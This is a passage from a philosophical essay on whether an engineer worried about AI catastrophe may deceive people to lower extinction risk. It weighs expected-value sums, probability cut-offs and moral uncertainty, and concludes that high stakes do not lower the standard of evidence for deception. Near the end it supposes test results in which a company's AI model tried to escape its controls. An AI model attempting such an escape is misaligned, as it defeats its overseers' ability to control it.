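But the same calculation would also justify far worse acts. At 1,000 to one, it would permit her to kill eight people. Even if she halved her estimate, or divided it by a hundred, it would still excuse theft, blackmail and fraud. This method of reasoning is flawed, because it lets anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster, including the man at the vaccine factory, excuse almost anything with a probability too small for anybody to check.

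People who take the stakes seriously have several answers. One is that the calculation leaves out the chance of making things worse. If Mira is 55 per cent confident that her plan would lower the risk by one in a million, and thinks it would otherwise raise the risk by the same amount, the expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 800. At 50.1 per cent it falls to 16 lives, and at 49.9 per cent it becomes an expected loss of 16. Nobody can know to within a fifth of a percentage point how likely one hidden engineer is to lower the risk. The disagreement about which company ought to slow down shows that some of these guesses may be close to 50 per cent.

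They also point out that honest work has the same stakes. If Mira could lower the risk by one in a million through open research, that too would be worth 8,000 lives. The size of the disaster gives her a reason to work on the problem, but she has a reason to deceive only if deception would lower the risk more than open research would, and she may well not know whether it would.

A third answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This stops the runaway sums, but any particular cut-off is hard to justify on principle. People rightly wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of a serious crash is minute. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes a related difficulty for strict duties, which is that a ban on killing does not settle how much risk of killing is acceptable. If the ban covers only certain death, it permits reckless acts, and if it covers every risk, nobody may drive. The paper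 also objects to a rule that ignores small risks and forbids all larger ones. When every option is above the cut-off, the rule demands the least risky one, even if it is only slightly safer and far worse in every other way.

A cut-off for dismissing tiny probabilities would also have to apply to the difference Mira would make to the risk of human extinction, which is tiny, rather than to the risk itself. Evan Hubinger puts that risk at more than 10 per cent, and nobody should dismiss it as tiny. People who defend drastic acts often argue that the risk is large but say little about how much difference the act would make.

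Others appeal to moral uncertainty. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 931 philosophers in which 24 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism and 26 per cent towards deontology, so Mira should not be sure that only results count. But this argument can also lead to extreme conclusions, because huge values can forbid any act as well as permit it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes a robot with 1 per cent credence in deontology and 99 per cent in utilitarianism. If the robot's version of deontology assigns much larger values to its duties, the 1 per cent can decide what it does. Similarly, someone who gave even slight credence to an absolute ban on lying, and weighted it heavily enough, could never lie, even to a murderer.

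I think the size of a threatened harm should not lower the standard of evidence for deceiving people to prevent it. 80,000 Hours similarly rules out violent protest, even for people who think violence is justified to draw attention to a possible AI disaster. A threshold deontologist can hold that very high stakes override the duty of honesty and still require good grounds for believing that the harm is coming, that the deception will help to prevent it and that no honest method would be enough.

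Mira might one day have such grounds. Suppose a friend shows her test results in which the company's model tried to escape its controls, and messages in which the company's leaders agree to hide those results from the government. She would then know of a wrong rather than fear one. But she could also show the results to a regulator, a court or a journalist, even though her fears alone had persuaded none of them. The better her evidence, the less she needs to deceive anyone, as long as somebody with power over the company will look at it. But Gerstein, who had been inside Belzec, told everyone he could reach, and no government acted on what he said.
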